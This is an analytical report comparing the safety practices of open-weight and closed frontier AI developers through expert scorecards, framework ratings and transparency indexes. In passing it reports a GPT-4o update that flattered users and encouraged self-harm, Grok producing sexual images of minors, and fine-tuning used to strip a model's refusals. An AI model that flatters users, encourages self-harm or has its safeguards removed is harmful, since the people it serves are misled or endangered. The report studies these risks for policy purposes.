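# Safety gaps between open-weight and closed frontier AI developers: evidence and explanations

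## What counts as an open-weight developer, and what counts as a safety practice

Some companies that build large AI models publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the model. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. A safety gap between the two groups would mean that one does less to find, reduce or report the risks of its models, or that its models are more dangerous. Whether such a gap exists depends a good deal on who counts as an open-weight developer and what counts as safety, and neither is obvious. The same company can publish some models' weights and withhold others. In October 2026, Meta published the weights of a strong model three days after launching a stronger one whose weights it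 kept private. In November, Alibaba withheld the weights of the successor to its flagship model, whose weights it had published in August.

### Weights, and what downloading them allows

A language model turns its input into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. The weights are, roughly, the multipliers in that arithmetic. They start out close to random, and training adjusts them step by step until the model predicts text well. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a policy report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, singles out the weights because they hold what the model has learned. Training is the expensive part, and anyone who has the weights can reuse or alter the model.

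An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so everyone else can use the model only as a hosted service.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but not everyone can run one at home. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the flagship of the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. They take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, and 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte each, which is far beyond a single consumer graphics card, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Smaller models are easier to run. Meta's open model has 816 billion weights, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes it running on two high-end desktop Macs. People without such hardware can rent the model from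 several cloud companies, which don't need Meta's servers to host it.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes what someone with a copy of a model can do that a customer of a hosted service cannot. They can run the model without monitoring and switch off any external filter. They can also fine-tune it (train it a little further on new examples), which may stop it refusing harmful requests or teach it something harmful, and then share the altered copy. The developer cannot recall a model released this way. When outside evaluation of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o showed that the model flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, one of its open-weight models, because the copies are on other people's machines.

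The same access also helps people who want to make models safer. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent safety researchers study a near-frontier model without asking the company for permission.

Unlike an open-weight developer, a closed developer can offer the same model with different safeguards to different customers. This works only as long as nobody else has the weights. Anthropic does this with its newest pair, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. They share the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic restricts it mainly to organisations that pass a verification programme.

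Releasing a model's weights also falls short of making it open source. In software, open source means that anyone may read, change and redistribute the code. For AI, the Open Source Initiative's standard requires more than the weights, including an account of the training data. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and training code, so that an outsider could in principle rebuild it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that released all three. But Mozilla also checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the required account of the training data. An outsider can examine and change a typical open-weight model without knowing what went into its training.

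Licences add further restrictions. Moonshot lets people use, modify and redistribute Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a firm that sells it as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must first sign an agreement with Moonshot, according to *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* in the Spanish-language Metro Libre. Such terms protect revenue. Licences can also forbid misuse, but this is hard to enforce once the files are out. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models although the licence forbade it. The definition of an open-weight model above ignores licence terms because the download matters more for safety.

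### Who releases what

The same company can release some models openly and keep others closed. OpenAI eventually published GPT-2 in 2019, kept GPT-3 closed in 2020 and returned to open weights with gpt-oss in 2025. The analyst firm RedMonk recounts this history in *How to Think About Open Weight Models* and counts 51% of the 96 models it tracks as open in some fashion. Classifying a company as an "open-weight developer" therefore requires choosing one model to represent it. This is usually the flagship, the most capable model the company offers at the time, because most comparisons evaluate flagships.

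The table sorts eleven developers this way, and several of its rows are only weeks old. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup drawing on the vendors' own pages, lists the new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba as API-only. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presents the Wonder models as the company's most capable and lists them as available through its API and its coding product. Among the open-weight releases, TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms Moonshot's, and the Russian report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) covers the trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (September 2026) is the source for Xiaomi.

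| Developer | Flagship, December 2026 | Release mode | Open-weight models beside a closed flagship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | None known |
| OpenAI (US) | GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | gpt-oss |
| Google DeepMind (US/UK) | Gemini 4 series | Closed | Gemma |
| Meta (US) | Muse Wonder series | Closed | Muse Spark Open, Muse Glimmer |
| xAI (US) | Grok 4 series | Closed | Older models: Grok-1, Grok 2.5 |
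| Alibaba (China) | Qwen4-Max | Closed | Qwen3.8-Max; smaller Qwen4 models promised |
| Mistral (France) | Mistral Large 4 | Open-weight | – |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 series | Open-weight | – |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | – |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open-weight | – |
| Xiaomi (China) | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Open-weight | – |

Alibaba is hard to classify. It publishes many smaller models and is commonly thought of as an open-weight developer, but the top of its range was open for only about three months. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts the new model with earlier Qwen flagships, but Qwen3.8-Max, from August 2026, was the first in the Max line to have public weights, according to a post on the Korean PyTorch forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Alibaba says that smaller Qwen4 models with open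 weights will follow, but TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* found no names, sizes or dates in the announcement.

Meta, by contrast, has moved partway back toward open weights. Its Llama models were open, its first Muse model was closed, and Muse Spark Open is now available to all. But the open model is version 1.2, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), and Meta already has Spark 1.3 and the larger Wonder models above it. Counting Meta as open because it publishes a strong model, or Alibaba as open because of its history, will produce different group averages than classifying each developer strictly by its flagship.

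Release timing also makes the distinction slightly less clear. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its API on 23 October and published the weights about two weeks later, so its flagship was in effect closed until then. RedMonk finds that Chinese developers typically wait 10 to 14 days. American developers have frequently taken a hundred days or more, and have not always released the weights.

### Three things that "safety gap" can mean

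"Safety practice" is used to mean what a developer does, how its model behaves as released, and how the model can behave after someone has tampered with it. A company can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Safety practice is what a developer does, and documents, to find, reduce or report risks. Two indicators in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) are whether independent experts had meaningful access to test the model before its public release, and whether the company runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can help with serious harm such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. The institute is a nonprofit, and a panel of seven outside experts does the grading for its index.

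Most of the evidence on practice comes from two kinds of document, safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a company's standing policy on which capabilities it regards as dangerous, how it will measure them, and what it will do when a model reaches a given capability level. The Future of Life Institute's panel judges frameworks on how well they identify risks, whether they turn vague tolerances into measurable thresholds, what countermeasures they attach to those thresholds, and who in the company is accountable for the result. A system card, or model card, is a report released with a particular model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards. Outsiders can use it to check whether the company kept its framework's commitments for that model.

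Meta says that it evaluated Muse Spark Open under its framework, that the model met the thresholds for release, and that the model card has the detailed results. Earlier, in July 2025, Özcan and colleagues noted that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight series of the time without a public assessment against its own framework. Stan reports that Alibaba says it removed training data meant to improve cyberattack skills from its latest model's training and added safety training on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. But Alibaba launched the model without a technical report or model card that would let anyone check these claims.

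The Future of Life Institute concedes that it relies mainly on public information, cannot verify what companies claim, and finds it hard to tell whether a company does little or just discloses little. This weakness affects any measure of safety practice, so a low score may reflect limited disclosure rather than limited practice.

Researchers test a model's behaviour as released by sending it a fixed set of prompts and counting, for instance, how many harmful requests it refuses. Stanford's AIR-Bench, one of the benchmarks that the index uses, draws its categories of harm from government regulations and company policies. Mistral has published its own figure for Large 4, an average refusal rate of 96.6% across three public tests, which it says is the highest of any open model. The figure does not show whether the tests covered the weights alone or the weights with the developer's filters. Closed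 models are normally tested with those filters running, whereas open models may be tested without them. Mistral warns that the protections on its API are not included in the download.

Behaviour after tampering means what a model does once someone has changed its weights. The index has an indicator for whether a provider prevents fine-tuning from disabling its safeguards. A more direct measure is what Casper and colleagues call a model tampering evaluation, in which the tester fine-tunes the model as an attacker would and then measures what it will do. Refusal rates before tampering are a poor guide to this behaviour, since fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour even in models that are fairly safe off the shelf. Some closed developers also sell fine-tuning as a service, and several of the attacks that Casper and colleagues cite used such services. Unlike open-weight developers, however,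 they can monitor the fine-tuning or withdraw the service.

Readers cannot always tell from a published grade alone whether a company's model refuses too little or its refusals are too easy to remove. For example, the Future of Life Institute puts its fine-tuning indicator under "Current Harms", along with the benchmark scores, watermarking, user privacy and military contracts, and its reviewers give a single grade for the whole category.

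An indicator that counts only filters and monitoring would also miss some precautions. Moonshot says it removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Metro Libre, the released model solves 81% of the problems on an internal test of hacking skill, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restriction. The reduction is modest and we have only the company's word for it, but unlike a filter, it is part of the weights and so is present in every copy of them.

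### The question

Do developers with an open-weight flagship model score lower than developers with a closed one on safety practices, on model behaviour as released, or on model behaviour after tampering? If so, does the release mode or something else cause the difference?

Releasing a model's weights rules out only some safety practices. An open-weight developer cannot ban the accounts of people who run its model on their own machines, so a low score for misuse monitoring may reflect only the fact that the weights are public. But the developer can still invite outside testers before release, write a safety framework and publish a full system card. If open-weight developers do less of these things, the reason must be something other than technical impossibility.

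Developers of open and closed models differ in much besides release mode. Four of the five developers with open flagships in the table are Chinese and the fifth is French, while all those with closed flagships except Alibaba are American. Open models also trail the best closed ones, by about four months on Mozilla's estimate, and a company with a less capable model may see less need to test it for catastrophic risks. Country, size and capability are therefore possible confounders, meaning that they vary with release mode and could produce the difference in scores by themselves. Eleven companies are too few for a statistical adjustment to separate these effects cleanly. Companies that release both open and closed models, such as Meta, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, allow a closer comparison because the country and management stay the same while the release mode changes.

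## Expert-graded scorecards of companies

The broadest comparison of AI developers' safety practices is the AI Safety Index, in which outside experts give companies letter grades. In the July 2026 edition, companies with closed flagship models took the top four places and companies with open-weight flagships took the bottom two. In between, Z.ai, an open-weight developer, scored higher than xAI, a closed one. SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, publishes a scorecard that covers only companies' written safety frameworks. On that scorecard, Meta, whose flagship was still open-weight at the time, scored slightly above Google DeepMind.

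### How the Index arrives at a grade

The Future of Life Institute chose nine companies for the July 2026 edition, mainly by how capable their models were on a public leaderboard in April. It also required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but the institute kept it for one more edition because the company was still investing heavily in frontier research. Moonshot and Xiaomi were not included, so the open-weight developers in this edition are Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral, with Alibaba as a mixed case.

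The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026. They drew on system cards, research papers, company policies, interviews with executives, news reports and benchmark results, and they sent every company a survey of 35 questions. They sorted what they found under 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators) covers the testing that a company actually did on its flagship, including dangerous-capability evaluations, access for outside testers before release, and bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws.
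- Current Harms (9) combines safety benchmarks with protection against fine-tuning, watermarking, privacy, past incidents and military use.
- Safety Frameworks (4) covers the quality of a company's published framework.
- Existential Safety (4) is about plans and research for controlling future AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance & Accountability (4) covers the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
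- Information Sharing (10) ranges from publishing a model's standing instructions to signing voluntary codes and supporting or opposing safety laws.

Seven reviewers from universities and nonprofits then graded only the domains they knew well. They graded each domain as a whole, and each reviewer decided how much each piece of evidence should count. The institute averaged their grades to get a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores for the overall score.

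Because every domain counts equally, an indicator in a small domain counts for more than one in a large domain. If a reviewer weighs the indicators within a domain evenly, each of the four governance indicators makes up 1/24 of the overall score, and each of the ten in Information Sharing makes up 1/60. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, so it accounts for an eighth of the total, more than four times the share of outside testing before release, which is one of six indicators in its domain.

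The letters follow the American grade-point scale, on which an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0, with 0.3 added for a plus or subtracted for a minus. A published F can stand for a score above zero. Mistral's five Fs and one D- would average about 0.1 if every F were zero, but its overall score is 0.33. An F seems to cover any score below 0.7, the value of a D-. xAI scored 0.65, just short of a passing grade.

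### Where the open-weight developers fall behind

The table gives the July 2026 results. It lists Alibaba as mixed because the company had not yet released the weights of its top models when the institute stopped collecting evidence. By then, Meta's flagship model was no longer open-weight.

| Company | Flagship | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
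|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | Closed | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Closed | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | Closed | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | Open-weight | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Mixed | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
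| xAI | Closed | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | Open-weight | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Open-weight | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The three open-weight developers are furthest behind the leaders in Risk Assessment and in Governance & Accountability. In Risk Assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, while Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F. The leaders document their dangerous-capability evaluations, run some of them on versions of the model that do not refuse requests, and work with outside testers. The Future of Life Institute found little or nothing of substance to assess at the companies with an F. Open-weight developers could do such testing too, and closed developers do not always test thoroughly. xAI, for example, got a D-, and one reviewer saw "gaping holes" in its risk assessment.

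The leaders' testing is far from complete. None of the nine companies tested its flagship model under review with a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment on whether a model makes people better at causing serious harm. OpenAI disclosed that its staff were using the model widely inside the company before outside testers had finished.

The F grades in Governance & Accountability have less to do with model safety. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only two companies with a published whistleblower policy, although Meta and Google DeepMind provided some details through the survey or in related policies. The reviewers had almost no evidence about Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral, and they disagreed about how to interpret this. Some found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation at these companies either. These grades are weak evidence about how the three companies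 treat employees who raise concerns, and they don't measure how carefully the companies test their models.

The difference is nearly as large in Safety Frameworks. None of the three open-weight developers has published a framework, and neither has Alibaba, though reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba a little credit for having dedicated safety teams. In Information Sharing, the three open-weight developers scored a D or D-, while the leaders scored a B- or better. Half of the ten indicators in this domain record whether a company has joined, signed, endorsed or answered something, such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or the institute's own survey.

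Current Harms is the domain with the most evidence on how models behave, and the pattern only partly holds there. Z.ai and Alibaba each have a C-, one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta and xAI. Reviewers credited Alibaba with better benchmark results than expected and marked xAI down for reports that its chatbot Grok had produced sexual images of minors. DeepSeek and Mistral did badly, and the institute singled out their weak benchmark results. The gap is small in Existential Safety only because no company does well. The best grade is a D+, and all six companies below the top three have an F.

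The leading closed developers therefore have mediocre grades. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger limits. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the findings suggest that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement.

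### How the scores changed between editions

The previous edition, from December 2025, shows hardly any difference between open-weight and closed developers outside the top three. Eight reviewers graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using evidence up to 8 November 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, the five companies below the leaders all scored between 0.98 and 1.17, a range smaller than the step from one letter grade to the next. xAI scored highest of the five, but Z.ai and Meta, whose flagship was still open-weight, were within 0.07 points of it.

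| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | -0.01 | Both times |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | -0.03 | Both times |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | -0.07 | Both times |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | July only |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | -0.24 | Both times |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | -0.11 | Neither time |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | -0.52 | December only |
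| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | -0.55 | Neither time |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | – | No |

By July, the same five companies' scores ranged from 0.47 to 1.32. Whether a company's models were open-weight or closed does not explain the changes in score well, because the two largest losses were nearly equal, and they were at xAI, a closed developer, and DeepSeek, an open-weight developer. Meta's score rose after it switched to a closed flagship, but the institute attributed the better grades to Meta having run more evaluations and added detail to its framework.

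Some of the changes in grades probably come from stricter marking. Risk Assessment grades fell for six of the eight companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, which both went from a B to a C+. It seems unlikely that six companies cut back their testing within seven months. Reviewers may have expected more as models became more capable, or the new panel, which had lost two of the December reviewers and gained one new one, may have graded more strictly. The institute had also added the indicators on incidents and military use, but these affect only Current Harms.

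The Index's first edition, in late 2024, graded companies on 42 indicators and gave an F to Meta, which was then focused on its open Llama models, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. Anthropic had the highest grade that year, a C.

### SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks

SaferAI rates only what a company has committed itself to in writing. In its July 2025 ratings, Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. SaferAI's researchers then extended the ratings to all twelve companies that had published a safety framework after a 2024 summit in Seoul, where governments had asked AI companies for such commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and a version revised in 2026 gives the updated scores.

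They assess each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions. Risk identification covers finding what could go wrong, including dangers that nobody has listed yet. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and the measurable thresholds that follow. Risk treatment covers precautions such as security against theft, filters and monitoring. Risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

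A criterion scores 0% if the framework does not mention it, 25% if the framework partly addresses it, and 75% if the framework addresses it thoroughly with minor gaps. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it. Stelling and colleagues publish the quotation and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores, so readers can see exactly where they disagree.

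The dimension scores in the table come from the 2026 version.

| Company | Overall, July 2025 | Overall, 2026 | Risk identification | Analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 22% | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% |
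| xAI | 18% | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |

All twelve scores are low, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best provision from any company on every criterion would score only 51%. The researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard and accept that a young industry may fall short of it.

Both sets of scores predate Meta's switch to a closed flagship. Meta's advantage over Google DeepMind came mainly from how it described threats. Its framework sets out concrete scenarios, such as an automated attack that takes over a well-defended corporate network, and lists the abilities a model would need for each. Google DeepMind's framework relied more on discretionary wording. In the 2025 criterion scores hosted by the Future of Life Institute (2025), Meta led on risk identification by 33% to 17%. By the 2026 version, that lead had shrunk to one point.

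Meta's overall lead of one or two points is too small to show that its framework was better, particularly since scores for single criteria can move in steps of 25 points. But the scores do show that a company with an open-weight flagship could write a framework about as good, by this standard, as a leading closed developer's. On risk treatment, Meta scored lower than Google DeepMind (20% versus 27%), but the lowest of all twelve companies was xAI, which keeps its flagship closed.

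Most of the current open-weight developers cannot appear in this ranking because they have no framework to rate. Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, promised one at Seoul but had not published it. Four other signatories, including the American company Inflection AI, had not published theirs either. DeepSeek and Alibaba neither signed the commitments nor published a framework. The lack of a framework is some of the firmest evidence in either scorecard of a difference in practice, because it is easy to check and does not depend on a grader's judgment.

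The scores have quickly become outdated. SaferAI updated its online ranking again in July 2026, and the 34% for Anthropic refers to a framework that the company has since replaced. Under the earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. It substantially revised the policy in February 2026, arguing that the overall risk depends on what all frontier developers do, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The Index's reviewers graded Anthropic after this change. Its grade for Safety Frameworks rose from a C+ to a B-, even though its commitment to pause had become weaker and one reviewer thought that the retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

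SaferAI's ratings and the Safety Frameworks domain of the Index are not independent, because the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence, although the Institute's own reviewers decide the grades. Those reviewers put Google DeepMind (C) slightly above Meta (C-). The gap was much larger on AI Lab Watch, a separate scorecard that also covers areas such as safety research and model cards, where Google DeepMind scored 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute such disagreements to what each scorecard covers. Meta did well on written commitments but less well when graders looked at a wider range of its work.

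### How far to trust the grades

Both scorecards can give a company a low grade for safety work that it does but doesn't disclose. To limit this problem, the Future of Life Institute uses indicators on which public evidence allows a meaningful comparison. Its Index therefore omits some important factors, including how much a company spends on protecting its weights from theft. Closed developers have more to lose from theft than companies that intend to publish their weights anyway, so the Index may leave out one way a closed developer can fail.

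SaferAI's researchers argue that companies should make their main commitments public, and that a poor framework deserves a poor score whatever the company does in private. But a good framework can also be misleading. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which committed to sharing evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card.

Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the Index's survey in July, and they had the four lowest scores. Between December and July, Meta started answering and rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI stopped answering and fell from fourth to seventh. In these figures, a company's rank is more closely associated with whether it answered the survey than with whether its models are open-weight or closed.

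Answering the questionnaire should have little direct effect on a company's overall score, because it is one of ten indicators in one of six domains. With even weights, it could move the score by only about 0.07 points. The indirect effect may be larger, because the answers also provide evidence for other domains, as they did for the whistleblower policies. But Z.ai answered both times and still received an F for Risk Assessment in July. A company with few safety practices may also have little reason to fill in a questionnaire about them, so its weak practices may partly explain both its silence and its low score.

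Small differences in scores are hard to interpret because reviewers set their own weights. The institute publishes the evidence but keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the reviewers agreed on a company. It defends the arrangement as a way to use expert judgement, and says that reviewers grade against absolute standards rather than against the other companies. It also concedes that letting reviewers choose their own weights is in tension with consistency. Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba is too small to mean much, but it would take very large disagreements among reviewers to erase the 1.13-point gap between Google DeepMind and Z.ai.

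The institute also has political views. Its president, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, blamed a lack of regulation when he discussed the December results with Fortune (2025). Some indicators reflect similar views. One records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. Another covers the company's stance on safety laws. A company that disagrees with the institute about policy can therefore lose marks even if it tests its models carefully.

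The institute tries to limit its own influence by selecting reviewers without conflicts of interest and leaving the grading to them, though its staff still choose the indicators and gather the evidence. It gives the reviewers background on Chinese regulation so that they don't judge Chinese companies purely by Western disclosure practices. The reviewers criticised OpenAI and Google DeepMind for their hostility to safety regulation, so the policy indicators do not simply favour closed developers.

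The institute's attitude to open weights matters more for this comparison. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised Meta to take "a more cautious stance toward releasing model weights". Any reviewers who share this view may lower a company's grade simply for releasing weights. The grade would then partly measure whether the company releases its weights, and we could not use it to show that open-weight developers are less careful in other respects. Reviewers do not grade indicators separately, so we cannot subtract this effect from the published scores.

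Mistral told AFP that the Index's framework does not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Tegmark replied that the institute had contacted Mistral many times about the survey without getting an answer. Mistral's objection is reasonable for an indicator such as protection against fine-tuning, but it doesn't excuse the lack of a safety framework, which the company had promised in Seoul.

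## What developers disclose about their models and tests

Counting what companies disclose takes less judgment than grading the quality of their tests and policies. On the Foundation Model Transparency Index of December 2025, developers with open-weight flagship models scored higher on average than developers with closed ones. Most of that lead comes from information about training data, computing power and model design. On safety, the two groups disclosed about the same amount. The open-weight developers' higher scores are therefore compatible with a separate finding by researchers that the documents released with open-weight models contain very little about tampering, a danger that sets these models apart from closed ones.

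### How the transparency index awards points

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people use to build many different products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used 100 indicators to score 13 companies that make these models. Each indicator covers one piece of information, and a company earns a point if it discloses that information in enough detail.

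Of the 100 indicators, 34 are "upstream" and cover what goes into a model, such as the sources of the training data and the computing power used for the final training run. Another 30 are "model" indicators, which cover its design, abilities, risks and release. One of these covers whether the developer evaluated the model's risks before release and published the results with it. The remaining 36 are "downstream" and cover what happens after release, including who uses the model and whether outsiders can report flaws.

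Two members of the team independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed in 89% of the 1,300 cases and settled the rest by discussion. Outsiders can check such points more easily than a letter grade, but the method treats all information as equally important. A company that discloses its final training run's water use gets as much credit as one that publishes a risk evaluation. For some indicators, a company can earn the point by stating that it lacks the information and naming the party that has it, such as its cloud provider.

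The team invited 23 companies to take part. Seven reported on their own practices, and the team used public documents to write reports on six others: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. The index omits the other ten, including Z.ai, which did not reply, and Nvidia and Microsoft, which declined. All three publish open-weight models, so the index covers only some of the important open-weight developers.

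### The thirteen scores

The table gives each company's total and two partial scores. The safety column adds up 22 indicators on risks, safeguards and monitoring after release. The last column adds up 30 indicators on training data, computing power and basic facts about the model, such as its size and architecture. Both partial scores are in points, converted from the percentages that Wan and colleagues publish for each topic. The totals marked ≈ are calculated from the 2024 scores, the reported changes since then and the published averages, and could be off by about a point.

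| Company | Flagship assessed | Release mode | Total (of 100) | Safety (of 22) | Data, computing power, model facts (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open-weight | 95 | 21 | 30 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Closed | ≈72 | 15 | 21 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Open-weight | 66 | 16 | 16 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Closed | ≈46 | 16 | 4 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | ≈41 | 11 | 5 |
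| Amazon | Nova Premier | Closed | 39 | 14 | 3 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | ≈35 | 17 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Open-weight | 32 | 2 | 10 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Open-weight | ≈31 | 7 | 10 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open-weight | 26 | 2 | 7 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | Closed | ≈18 | 8 | 0 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Closed | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Closed | 14 | 2 | 1 |
| *Average, five open-weight* | | | ≈50 | 9.6 | 14.6 |
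| *Average, eight closed* | | | ≈35 | 10.6 | 4.4 |

The summary page for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) shows that the five open-weight developers score higher on average than the closed developers, both overall and in each of the three domains. But their scores vary widely. IBM's 95 is the highest score in the index's three years, and AI21 Labs comes third, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are much better known, are all in the bottom half. Without IBM, the open-weight lead would shrink from about 15 points to about 4.

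The AI Safety Index, on which open-weight developers did badly, did not grade IBM or AI21 Labs in its December 2025 or July 2026 edition. Those two companies raise the open-weight average on the other index. The two indexes' results differ much less for the companies that both cover. Anthropic leads the large developers on both, while DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI do poorly on both.

IBM and AI21 Labs, like Writer, the closed developer in second place, sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues put only one other company in this category, Amazon, which is in sixth place. Corporate customers may ask a supplier where its data came from and how it tested the model, so the apparent effect of open weights could partly be due to having corporate customers.

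The release modes in the table date from mid-2025. Since then, Meta has moved to a closed flagship and Mistral to an open-weight one. Mistral's low score therefore lowers the closed group's results in this table, but its low grade in the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index lowers the open-weight group's.

A company's transparency can also change a lot while its release mode stays the same. Meta's transparency score fell by 29 points between 2024 and 2025, although the company still published its flagship model's weights. Some of the drop may come from changes to the indicators, since Wan and colleagues made many of them stricter, wrote 55 new ones and left only nine unchanged. But those changes can't explain the whole drop, because Anthropic, Google and Amazon lost six points or fewer.

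### Safety indicators and the rest

The 30 indicators on data, computing power and the model itself account for about ten points of the fifteen-point gap between the two groups. The table below breaks down both partial scores by topic.

| Topic | Indicators | Open-weight average | Closed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the model | 4 | 80% | 13% |
| How the developer acquired its data | 12 | 52% | 18% |
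| Size, contents and availability of the data | 5 | 32% | 5% |
| Computing power, energy and emissions | 9 | 40% | 17% |
| Risks | 5 | 40% | 28% |
| Safeguards in the model | 5 | 32% | 40% |
| Monitoring after release | 7 | 40% | 45% |
| Safeguards in products built on the model | 5 | 64% | 83% |

Open-weight developers earn some of these points almost automatically. Publishing the weights is one of the 100 indicators, and anyone who downloads them can work out how many there are and much of how the model is built, so the developer has little reason to keep this secret. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each earn three of the four points for basic facts about the model, while six of the eight closed developers earn none.

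The well-known open-weight developers disclose nearly as little about where their training data came from as the closed ones do, and the weights do not reveal it. Of the twelve points for data acquisition, Alibaba and DeepSeek each score two and Meta scores four, while AI21 Labs scores eleven and IBM scores all twelve. Of the 13 companies, only IBM released code that others can use to train and run its model.

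Closed developers score one point higher on average than open-weight developers on the 22 safety indicators. That difference means little because scores range from 2 to 21 among open-weight developers and from 2 to 17 among closed ones. DeepSeek and Alibaba disclose as little about safety as xAI and Midjourney do.

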